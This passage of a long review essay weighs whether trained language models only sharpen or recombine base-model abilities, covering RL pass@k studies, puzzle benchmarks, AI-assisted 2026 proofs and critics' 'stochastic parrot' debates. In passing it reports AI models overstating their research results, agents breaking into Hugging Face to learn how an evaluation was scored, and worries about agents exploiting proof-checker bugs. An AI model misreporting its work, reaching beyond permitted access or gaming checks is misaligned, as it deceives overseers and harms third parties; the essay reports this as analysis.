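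Both descriptions of the mechanism are accurate. The disagreement is about competence, specifically whether the trained model can solve problems that the base model couldn't. "Couldn't" is hard to define here, because even random typing would eventually produce a correct proof given unlimited attempts. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, notes that standard training can't reach an output whose initial probability is exactly zero. But a neural network never gives any token a probability of exactly zero, so this limit doesn't rule out any output.

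### One attempt or 256

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, settled on a practical limit. They gave base models and their trained versions up to 1,024 attempts at each problem, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. If a model has the same chance p of solving a problem each time, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

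pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts therefore has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256.

The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, before and after reinforcement learning on part of Omni-MATH, a collection of competition problems.

| Problems | One attempt, before | One attempt, after | 256 attempts, before | 256 attempts, after |
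|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH, used in training | 9.9% | 42.5% | 67.2% | 64.3% |
| Omni-MATH, held back | 10.2% | 28.3% | 69.1% | 63.9% |
| MATH500 | 34.5% | 76.3% | 96.2% | 95.4% |

The trained model was far better on a single attempt, but with 256 attempts the base model solved slightly more problems. Yue and colleagues found the same reversal with other models, and in programming and visual mathematics. In one comparison on the 30 AIME problems of 2024, the base model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 19, all among those 23.

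Yue and colleagues also measured how likely the base model was to produce the trained model's solutions. The solutions resembled those the base model was already most likely to write, although the test covered only two problems. The researchers conclude that the trained models' reasoning abilities come from the base model and are limited by it.

Other studies support the sharpening view. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school-level word problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Before that training, the model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed another small model through 13 stages of training, using probes to test whether its activations showed that a piece of reasoning contained a mistake. The probes did about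 equally well throughout, so the training hadn't given the model a clearer internal signal of error. But the share of problems the model could solve in 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, which fits poorly with the idea that training narrows a model's range.

The sharpening view gives a sceptic limited support. If it is right, a model that had only learned to predict text could already solve two thirds of those competition problems some of the time, which is more than the comparison to autocomplete suggests. For someone who asks a question once, the rise from about 10% to 42% is what matters. Competence also requires some reliability, and a student who solves a type of problem once in a hundred tries doesn't have it.

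The distillation result is a problem for the view that imitation limits what a model can do. Yue and colleagues also tested a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and it solved clearly more problems than its base model however many attempts the two were given. In these tests, copying a stronger model extended what a model could do, but rewarding right answers did not.

### Right answers from wrong working

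An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model given hundreds of attempts may reach the right one through faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked for this by hand on the hardest AIME problems that the base model had solved. They found sound reasoning for five of six problems and excluded a seventh as unclear.

One of the solutions printed as correct shows how easily mistakes can go unnoticed. The problem asks how many of the 900 residents of Aimeville own a diamond ring, a set of golf clubs, a garden spade and a bag of candy hearts. The base model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. Later it works out 437 + 2 × 234 as 805 instead of 905. Both figures are 100 too low, so the mistakes cancel when the model subtracts the second from the first, and it reaches the right answer of 73.

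Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that lucky answers inflate the base models' scores. They had another language model check the working several times, and counted a solution only if both the working and the answer were right. They compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning. Judged by answers alone, the base model caught up after enough attempts, as Yue and colleagues had found. When the working also had to be right, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

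The advantage was less clear on two easier tests, and it disappeared on a third that includes many physics problems. The model that checked the working also makes mistakes, though Wen and colleagues confirmed some of its assessments by hand. Lucky answers can't fully explain why the base models caught up, because they also caught up in programming, where a program that passes all its tests is rarely a lucky guess.

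Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding only correct answers can improve a model's reasoning. Suppose one attempt in ten has sound reasoning, which leads to the right answer 90% of the time, and faulty reasoning does so 20% of the time. The average reward is then 0.27. Attempts with sound reasoning average 0.9, far above that, and faulty ones average 0.2, a little below, so training makes sound reasoning more common. But it also reinforces faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Late in their own training run, the model got most of the easier questions right, but a substantial share of its solutions still contained flawed reasoning.

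### Problems with no success to reinforce

The scoring formula shows why reinforcement learning might get stuck within the base model's range. When the model fails every attempt at a problem, each attempt scores zero, so it learns nothing from the problems that would extend its range.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) got around this in *RL Grokking Recipe* by adapting Manufactoria, a 2010 online game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They wrote new puzzles in their own programming notation, so the solutions couldn't have been in any model's training text. In one family of puzzles, the program must recognise tapes that contain a certain sequence of colours. A model with 4 billion parameters failed all 100 test puzzles, with 128 attempts at each.

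Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed, and the model began to solve whole puzzles, though less than 1% of the time. When they switched back to rewarding only complete solutions, the success rate barely changed for about 450 steps and then rose sharply to nearly 100%.

This is strong evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning can only sharpen abilities a model already has. The model failed in all 12,800 attempts before training and succeeded in nearly all attempts afterwards. The partial credit did give the model information it lacked, but only as a count of passed tests, and the model had no solution to copy.

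On a different task, simulating bouncing balls, the trained models coped with harder versions and with new combinations of familiar features, but did badly when a problem needed an unfamiliar kind of solution. *OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar result in mathematics, where accuracy mostly stayed near zero on problems that needed a new strategy.

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained models in three rounds. In each round, they found 20 problems near the limit of what a model could solve, trained it on a teacher's worked solutions, and then returned to reinforcement learning. Across five models, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Some of the gain may come from imitating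 the teacher.

According to *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), even ordinary reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve some problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts. Further training on problems the model already handles well then reduces the variety of its attempts, and the resulting losses hide these gains. The base model may have failed some of these problems through bad luck, since a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts has about a 60% chance of failing it 256 times in a row. Luck is a much less plausible explanation for the Manufactoria result.

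### New combinations of old skills

A model might also gain a new ability by combining skills it already has. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested this with made-up operations on strings of letters. For example, one operation might reverse a string and another double every letter, and the combined task would be to do one after the other. Models that already knew the separate operations learned to combine them through reinforcement learning. They could then handle combinations they hadn't practised, including longer ones. Next-token training on the same data didn't produce this ability.

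The last result is directly relevant to the charge of imitation, since the two kinds of training used the same material and only one taught the general skill. But *Select and Improve* (2026) found a different result with chains of algebra problems. There, reinforcement learning extended a model's ability to combine steps only if the model had already seen some two-part examples. A model that had the separate skills but had seen no such examples did not improve.

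Two other studies used controlled training data to find out when new combinations appear. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), reinforcement learning produced new combinations when the model had already learned the components well. When the model had memorised examples of the finished task, reinforcement learning only made existing solutions more likely. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* describes experiments in a small artificial world of symbols, where the researchers knew everything in the pretraining data. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with many more attempts.

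*Primitives and Paths* (2026) reasonably concludes that sharpening can't explain every gain, because a model may have all the parts of a solution without ever having produced a complete one. A sceptic may reply that this is still only recombination. The mathematical results of 2026 are a harder test of that charge.

Researchers have also looked inside models for signs of new abilities. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features that seem to appear only with reinforcement learning. One responds to "The final answer is" and another to "we can write", so at least some may reflect new habits of presentation rather than new ways of reasoning.

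The studies disagree partly because they start from different models and tasks. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) reproduced both outcomes with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They pretrained it on a dataset in which some digits were common and others rare. Reinforcement learning on the common digits then narrowed the range it could recognise. Using the rare digits instead widened that range at first, but with longer training the network began to forget the common ones.

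Nguyen and colleagues think that language models behave similarly, and report that reinforcement learning leaves them close to the base model internally. In mathematics, where the base model already knows a lot, forgetting can cancel out what the trained model learns from hard problems. On unfamiliar puzzles the model has little to forget, so its gains are visible. This would explain why Yue and colleagues saw a narrower range in competition mathematics, while Sun and colleagues saw a leap in Manufactoria.

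### *The Illusion of Thinking*

Parshin Shojaee, who worked on the digit experiment, had earlier led a much more famous study at Apple. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles that could be made steadily harder. In the best known, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks need 7, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023.

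Shojaee and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with versions that don't write long reasoning. On easy puzzles, the ordinary versions did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On harder ones, the reasoning models did better, even when both kinds could use the same total number of tokens. On the hardest, both scored zero. Sceptics like to cite this paper, but its results on the harder puzzles are also evidence that reasoning models can do something their ordinary counterparts can't.

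As the puzzles approached this point, the reasoning models began to write less working, though they were well short of their output limits. Giving them the solution method in the prompt barely helped. Claude could make more than 100 correct moves with ten disks, but it went wrong after about four moves in a version of River Crossing that takes only 11. Actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that River Crossing puzzles with many pairs are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few of them in training. This resembles the cipher experiments, in which models did worse on rarer tasks.

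*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply whose human author credits the chatbot Claude Opus with most of the writing, objects that such tests can't distinguish "reasoning from typing". A model has to write out every move, and Shojaee and colleagues allowed at most about 64,000 tokens. They also asked for the complete list of moves in both the working and the answer. If a move takes ten tokens, writing the solution twice takes about 20,000 tokens with ten disks but 82,000 with twelve.

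The objection holds for the largest puzzles but not for the collapse, which began at seven or eight disks. In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than twelve disks and pointed out that the models went wrong early. With eight disks, the first mistake typically came around move 40 of 255.

Critics also found that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that a boat for three people can carry at most five pairs across safely, but the original study had scored models as failing with six or more pairs. The revised paper leaves these cases out, explaining that "the puzzle dynamics shift considerably" at that size, though a plainer explanation is that the puzzles were impossible. Shojaee and colleagues are still right that the models mostly failed with three pairs, which is solvable.

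A third objection is that small errors add up over a long solution. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time will complete 255 moves without a mistake only 8% of the time. Shojaee and colleagues answer that R1 still collapsed when they set the temperature to zero. This shows that random token choice isn't the cause, but a network can also make mistakes when it always picks its most probable token. Their figures contain a better answer. If the models made one mistake every 40 moves at every puzzle size, they would solve the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, less than half the time. Claude solved it almost every time, so its error rate must have risen as the puzzles grew.

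A short program can print every move of the Tower of Hanoi for any number of disks, and many models can write one. Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to test reasoning, as a teacher might by asking a student to solve by hand an integral that software could solve instantly. That is a fair reason to ban tools from an experiment, but a test of what a model can accomplish, or what damage it could do, should include the tools it will have in use.

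The collapse is good evidence that the models tested couldn't reliably carry out a long procedure in text, even when they had the instructions. It is weaker evidence about imitation, because a system that understood the method but lost its place might fail in the same way as one that only repeated familiar solutions. *The Illusion of Thinking* does not claim to tell the two apart from scores alone, and the early mistakes are compatible with both.

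Researchers still use these puzzles. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) includes River Crossing among its tests and writes the safety rule as a formula so that a program can check every step. However, the thresholds in the Apple study are for models from early 2025. Their failure at eight disks, like GPT-3's failure at five-digit sums, doesn't establish where a newer model fails, which has to be tested separately.

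## New mathematics and the claim that models only recombine

A model that solves the Tower of Hanoi may only be repeating a solution printed in many textbooks. Unsolved problems are a better test of whether a model only imitates, because the training text contains no solution to copy. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems solved a great many previously unsolved problems.

If a model correctly answers an open question, that refutes the claim that it can only restate what people have written. It is harder to test the claim that a model can only blend what people have written, as Chiang thought ChatGPT did, because every new proof uses old theorems, whether a person or a model writes it.

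### 722 manuscripts

On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems. Retraction Watch (October 2026) reports in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later because of a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026) writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The release covers fewer than one in ten of those problems, but a single prompt gives a person little chance to steer the model towards a proof.

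One manuscript proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems it is infeasible to find even slightly better approximate answers than the standard method gives. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quotes her first impressions on his blog (Aaronson (2026), in *Shtetl-Optimized*). She found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without an AI's help. But she also wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", which was neither of the two codes she would have expected. A code here is a scheme for writing data with built-in redundancy.

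On November 24, a model produced a result that contradicted what most experts believed. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps by the textbook method. In the late 1960s Volker Strassen found a method with a smaller exponent, and researchers have been lowering it ever since. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the lowest possible exponent was 2. OpenAI proved that it is exactly 9/4. Doubling n therefore multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the textbook method and 4 if the exponent were 2.

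A system that repeated the experts' favourite guess would have answered 2. Nobody can get a proof by averaging 2 and the best exponent that people had reached without AI, about 2.37, even though 9/4 lies between them.

### The cheapest network

The spanning tree result is easier to analyze. Suppose an engineer wants to connect some towns by road as cheaply as possible and knows the price of every possible road. The cheapest set of roads that links all the towns is the minimum spanning tree. If the possible roads form a single ring of five, the engineer should leave out the most expensive one, which takes four price comparisons to find.

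For other networks, the engineer can use Joseph Kruskal's 1956 method, which is to go through the roads from cheapest to most expensive and build each one unless it would close a loop. Suppose the prices are 1 for A–B, 2 for B–C, 3 for A–C, 4 for C–D and 5 for B–D. The engineer builds A–B and B–C, skips A–C because those towns are already connected, and finishes with C–D, for a total of 7.

Kruskal's method first sorts the roads by price, which takes about 19 comparisons per road for a million roads and about 29 for a billion. For decades, computer scientists wanted to know whether an algorithm could solve the problem in linear time, meaning that some fixed number of steps per road would always be enough, however large the network. They had found a linear-time algorithm that relied on random choices. The best known method without randomness missed linear time only by a factor that stays below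 five for any network anyone could store. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls this "ridiculously" close. Moshkovitz had spent about two years on this problem as well.

Earlier researchers had supplied a large part of the solution. In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published an algorithm that is as fast as any can be, apart from a constant factor. It finds the best strategies for tiny networks by exhaustive search and uses those strategies to solve large ones. Its running time is proportional to the number of price comparisons that the best possible method needs, but nobody knew how fast that number grows.

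On November 23, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song (2026) supplied the missing part in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* by proving that a fixed number of comparisons per road is enough. As Bosagh Zadeh (2026) explains in *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree*, linear running time then follows from Pettie and Ramachandran's work. A linear-time algorithm had in effect been in print for 24 years before anyone could prove that it ran in linear time.

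Other researchers quickly built on the proof. One worked out a limit of 944 comparisons per road, and Bosagh Zadeh lowered it to 5.824 before the end of the month. His algorithm starts by finding the cheapest road out of a town and merging the two towns it connects, an idea from Otakar Borůvka's 1926 method. After six rounds, it uses an adapted procedure from the new proof.

Khanna, Putterman and Song write that the main ideas in their paper were "entirely generated by AI", namely the model 6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They say they verified the proof, then simplified and clarified it. Researchers have little reason to give away credit for solving a famous problem, so their account is quite credible. But it covers only the ideas in the new proof. People had chosen the problem and had discovered, 24 years earlier, that counting comparisons would settle it.

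### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859, and it amounts to a claim about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A smooth formula gives an estimate of 78,628 primes below one million. The true number is 78,498, so the error is 130. According to the hypothesis, the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number you count up to, which is 1,000 for one million.

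On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical arguments. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have written in total. Alpöge also tried to produce a readable version, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

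Alpöge described the division of labour in a short note, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof derives from an argument by Sergei Stepanov about a related problem in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's argument relies on the fact that a polynomial can have the same zero several times, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers.

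Alpöge steered the work towards combining two ideas that had succeeded in a simpler setting. This led him and Claude to try a chain of "theta lifts", an existing technique for turning one highly symmetric function into another, with each link serving the same purpose as a repeated zero. Claude then proposed using √X links for a sum over the first X numbers, so a sum over a million numbers would need a thousand links. Alpöge expected this to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

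Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* notes that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding the model. It is therefore weaker evidence of what a model can do alone than the October manuscripts or the spanning tree proof. The article also quotes an expert who thought Alpöge's explanation "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously.

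### Plausible text and checked proofs

A bad proof can look just like a good one. Let a and b be equal numbers. Then a² = ab, and subtracting b² from both sides gives a² − b² = ab − b². This can be written as

(a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b)

Cancelling (a − b) leaves a + b = b. Since a equals b, this means that 2b = b, so 2 = 1.

Every line looks like school algebra, and a model could easily write it because similar lines are common in its training text. The mistake is cancelling a − b, which is invalid because a − b is zero. Lean allows the cancellation only if the author supplies a proof that a − b isn't zero. No such proof exists, so Lean rejects the line, no matter how familiar it looks or how confidently somebody wrote it.

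Text that only sounds right is even less likely to work as a proof when the proof is long. A writer who averaged one random mistake per million lines would have about one chance in 24 million of writing 17 million lines without a mistake. However, models don't have to write a proof in one go. They can submit a piece to Lean, read the error message and try again. Lean helps by rejecting mistakes, but something else has to come up with the ideas.

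A Lean proof can still mislead if it proves a statement other than the one its author advertised, or if it exploits a bug in the program that checks it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) covers both possibilities. The wording of the hypothesis came from Mathlib, a shared library of Lean mathematics, where experts had already vetted it. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof.

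In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that people found many bugs in Lean's checkers in 2026, after AI models became very good at finding bugs. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit one to avoid writing a difficult proof. Breitner had never seen an agent try this unless somebody asked it to, but he built a checker that comes with a proof that it can't accept a false proof, and this checker accepted Alpöge's.

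About 45% of the October manuscripts came with code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). For the rest, readers have to find any mistakes. A sign error can be hard to spot because the text reads just as fluently with it.

### Work without a quick check

Models have done much worse at inventing new methods for AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, describes a test in which models tried to match the gain from a recent human-invented training method they had not seen. After the models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models also overstated their results when they wrote them up.

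Two newer models that had already been exposed to the human method did better but still didn't fully solve the task. This fits the idea that models are good at using published work and poor at going beyond it. But the newer models may also have done better because they were more capable in general, and the test can't separate the two explanations.

The task had a measurable goal, so being checkable in principle isn't enough. The speed, cost and quality of each check matter too. Lean can quickly test a small step in a proof and identify the line that fails. A training experiment takes time and money, and a disappointing score doesn't show which decision was wrong.

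In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If they are right, the mathematical results are a poor guide to how well models will run a business or design a building, where nothing like Lean exists to check the work.

The Remote Labor Index measures work closer to this kind. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients paid for, and scores them by how often the result is at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

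The best model still fell short on nearly three projects in five. But the top success rate rose from one in forty to two in five in only 13 months, so models are improving quickly at this kind of work too. The index is weaker evidence of originality, because a freelancer can satisfy most clients without an original idea.

### Recombination in human mathematics

People also make discoveries by combining old ideas. *Linear Time Algorithms Based on Multilevel Prefix Tree for Finding Shortest Path* (2007) includes a 1985 algorithm by Michael Fredman and Robert Tarjan in its history of the spanning tree problem. Fredman and Tarjan combined the methods of Borůvka, Kruskal and Robert Prim to get a faster one, and it would be odd to say they had only imitated those three.

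The hard part is choosing what to combine. There are about 8 × 10¹⁷ ways to pick five results from a list of 10,000. A computer that tried a million combinations per second would need roughly 26,000 years to try them all, and would still have to work out how to fit each set of five together. The mathematician Henri Poincaré argued more than a century ago that invention consists largely of avoiding useless combinations. A model that finds the right combination among so many must have some way of judging which are promising, whether or not that judgement resembles a mathematician's intuition.

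The neuroscientist Tony Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by searching far more moves than a person could. On this view, a model's advantage is that it has read the literature of every field and can search all of them at once. Zador sorted the steps of five computer-checked proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof covered 12 fields, the most of the five, and 29% of the links between its steps joined different fields.

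Zador warns that he isn't a mathematician and that software did the sorting, largely from file names. A proof of 17 million lines might also touch more fields simply because it is long. But the result is consistent with what mathematicians had told him about proofs found with AI.

He also recalls that in March 2026 Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, said a problem like the Riemann hypothesis would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between previously unconnected areas. In October Tao said the hypothesis was still beyond AI, and guessed that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. The proof came five weeks later. As far as mathematicians can tell so far, it needed no new type of mathematics, so it may turn out to use the sort of connection Tao described.

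Some mathematicians object to giving a machine credit for such work. The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of them have signed since June 2026, says that AI "may obscure, but does not replace, the collective human labor behind a result". This is true of the spanning tree proof, which would have been far less useful without Pettie and Ramachandran. But it is a claim about credit, and the same could be said of nearly any human theorem. In a reply quoted by Quanta Magazine, the mathematician Timothy Gowers discussed an earlier result, an OpenAI model's disproof of a conjecture about distances between points. He wrote that the model used "some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but that nobody has credited the solution itself to a human, and he didn't think anybody should.

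The claim that models only recombine must therefore mean something narrower to distinguish models from mathematicians. It might mean that models can't invent new concepts. The strange code in the Unique Games proof looks like a counterexample, but someone may find that it is a variation on a known one. Few people have had time to study any of these proofs closely.

### What is left of the two claims

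The competence claim that a language model can't discover anything new is false. A sceptic can still defend some weaker claims. One, which Epoch AI's test supports, is that models discover much less when their attempts are hard to check. Such a claim needs regular updating, as the Remote Labor Index shows. Another is that people still supply the important questions. Riemann proposed the Riemann hypothesis, and the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture. The results of 2026 give little evidence about whether a model could come up with a question worth a century of work, and Lean can't check whether a question is interesting.

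The claim that models don't understand is easier to reconcile with new mathematics than the claim that they only recombine. Lean checks whether a proof is valid by applying rules to symbols, and nobody thinks it understands prime numbers. Because form alone settles whether a formal proof is correct, the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment could become an excellent mathematician without ever encountering the things that words refer to.

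It is also unclear what would count as understanding the Riemann proof, since no person understands it yet either. Zador suggests that people feel they understand a theory when it is small enough to run in their heads. By that standard, a model could provide evidence of understanding by reducing the 17 million lines to an argument a mathematician can follow. The 250,000-page version failed to do this. Moshkovitz got a slightly better result with the Unique Games paper. When she asked Astra what one of the paper's central constructions achieved, it pieced together a reasonable answer from claims scattered throughout the text.

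## How sceptics have kept, changed or dropped the comparisons

A critic can accept a computer-checked proof and still believe that the model that found it doesn't know what its words mean. But that belief is little help in predicting what models can do, and critics have responded to this problem in different ways. Some still use the parrot comparison to describe text without meaning, and some have narrowed it. Others prefer to compare a model to a library catalogue, or call its output bullshit in a philosopher's sense of the word. Most took these positions before the mathematical results of autumn 2026, but agents that write and run software were already making "autocomplete" sound dated.

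### Wording and mechanism

Bender has kept the parrot, and with the researcher Nanna Inie she has extended her argument to everyday vocabulary. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, object to saying that a chatbot answers questions, or even that it makes mistakes, because such wording can hide how much it differs from a thinking person. In June 2026 they followed this with a list of substitutes, *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*. These are some of them:

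| Usual wording | Bender and Inie's substitute |
|---|---|
| artificial intelligence | probabilistic automation |
| image recognition | image labeling |
| hallucination | undesirable output |
| goal | success condition |
| chatbots are good at … | chatbots are good for … |
| AI agent | probabilistic, unverified software manipulator |

They recommend describing a system by what people build or use it to do, and making people the subject of the verb. "ChatGPT assisted students" becomes "the students used ChatGPT".

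Some of these changes are improvements. "Image labeling" is more exact than "image recognition", and the sentence about the students now shows who decided to use the chatbot. Other changes lose information. Calling an invented court case an undesirable output doesn't distinguish it from swearing or the refusal of a reasonable request. Bender and Inie accept this vagueness because they think the system produces true and false text in the same way, so only its readers can tell the difference. "Unverified" is also wrong for a proof that Lean has accepted.

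The advice is hardest to follow when writing about agents. One could write that OpenAI's software manipulators broke into Hugging Face, which keeps the company in view, as Bender and Inie intend. But preventing another break-in also requires knowing why the agents went there when nobody had told them to. According to METR, they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. "Success condition" describes the score, but not the intermediate aim of finding out how to get it. People usually call that aim a goal, and it is hard to explain the episode without a similar word.

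Ishani Ray, of Weill Cornell Medicine, and Olivia Guest, of Radboud University in the Netherlands, also want to keep the parrot comparison, but not as a put-down. *Contra Literacy-Laundering* (Ray and Guest, 2026) criticises both people who use it to puncture hype and people who soften their criticism whenever the models improve. In their view, both groups ask whether language models work, when they should ask "what kind of working is happening and at whose cost". They think the comparison, used with "mechanistic precision", shows what people lose when they hand their thinking over to statistical pattern-matching, and who bears the consequences. They are especially concerned about mental and caring work that society associates with women.

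These harms, however, don't depend on how the model works. A student who gets a friend to write her essay misses the same practice as one who uses a chatbot, even though the friend understands every word. Clerks who are replaced lose their wages whether or not the replacement understands the letters it writes. To describe the mechanism precisely, critics would also have to cover training on checkable answers and how a model plans a rhyme, and "statistical pattern-matching" describes those no better than "parrot" does.

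The newsletter essay *In defense of stochastic parrots* (February 2026) keeps the comparison while accepting that the models are useful to millions of people. Its author, who writes about education, thinks this usefulness is the problem, because students like chatbots for sparing them the effort they would learn from. He compares chatbots to an enormous handgun that a man he met in a Texas shop was buying after six rattlesnakes got into his house. One could accept that the gun was useful to the man and still want to ban guns.

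That argument would work without the parrot, and the essay's case for the parrot is weaker. It says the model learns by guessing the next word until it is right and noting the results in a "statistical word ledger", which resembles a table of word counts more than a neural network. Bender and Margaret Mitchell objected to the essay because it called them AI skeptics and implied that they meant "stochastic parrot" as derogatory. The author kept "skeptics" but withdrew "derogatory".

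Ted Chiang has also moved closer to the claim about communicative intent. In "Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art", a *New Yorker* essay from August 2024, he argued that art results from a large number of choices. He estimated that writing a 10,000-word story involves about 10,000 choices, while writing a 100-word prompt involves about 100 and leaves the program to fill in the rest. He also argued that a chatbot, like a phone's autocomplete, has no intention of communicating anything. He gave no test for this claim, as he had for the JPEG comparison, so improvements in models don't count against it. The argument about choices is easier to dispute, since a person who rejects 50 drafts and rewrites the next one has made many choices that don't appear in the first prompt.

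### Parrots in a flock

Eryk Salvaggio thinks critics should admit that the systems are improving. Salvaggio (2026), in *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI*, writes that the parrot description still holds, but that agents stack the parrots into what he calls a "stochastic flock". One model writes code, for example, and others run it or check it. He compares this with the programs that trade shares at high speed. (The plural noun for parrots, he points out, is a pandemonium.)

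Salvaggio mostly worries about people using software that nobody has properly reviewed. He imagines a household budget program written for a single man, with a fixed figure that causes overdraft fees when a single mother uses it. A small town might generate a program to schedule rubbish collection, then find that the program has been sending residents' requests to a spreadsheet and deleting the spreadsheet every night. Because these programs appear to work, their mistakes go unnoticed for longer than a crash would.

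He also argues that errors accumulate in a flock, but that depends on how well the agents check each other, which can't be inferred from the word "flock". An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a five-step job correctly only 77% of the time. If a second agent catches and corrects nine mistakes out of ten, each step is right 99.5% of the time, and the whole job about 97.5% of the time. This assumes that the two agents don't share blind spots, though two copies of the same model may well do so.

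Salvaggio has since had doubts about the phrase "stochastic parrot". In *On Flocks*, a later post on his newsletter Cybernetic Forests, he recalls defending it to a room of agent designers in San Francisco and concluding that many people stop listening as soon as they hear it. Margaret Mitchell had also published a piece whose headline denied that AI is a stochastic parrot, although Salvaggio warns that there is more to the piece than its headline.

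When Salvaggio announced on Bluesky that he was stepping back from the parrot for describing agents, Bender replied that the hostility to the phrase was "not unrelated to misogyny". Salvaggio agreed. Bender asked him to consider the privilege that let him avoid that hostility by abandoning the phrase. She also said that she had at first stopped reading his essay after its opening sentence, "AI technology is advancing." Later she asked which systems he meant and how he was measuring their progress. He answered that he meant language models that write code, and had claimed only that they had become better to use.

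Salvaggio maintains that expert criticism of language models never depended on the models being useless. This is true of criticism about energy use, prejudice in the training data and badly paid workers, which would matter just as much if the models were excellent. But Bender and Koller predicted that a system trained only on text would fail in unfamiliar situations, and Bender still says that a chatbot's statements are true only "by chance". Progress is evidence against claims like these, so a critic who admits that the models have improved has to give some of them up.

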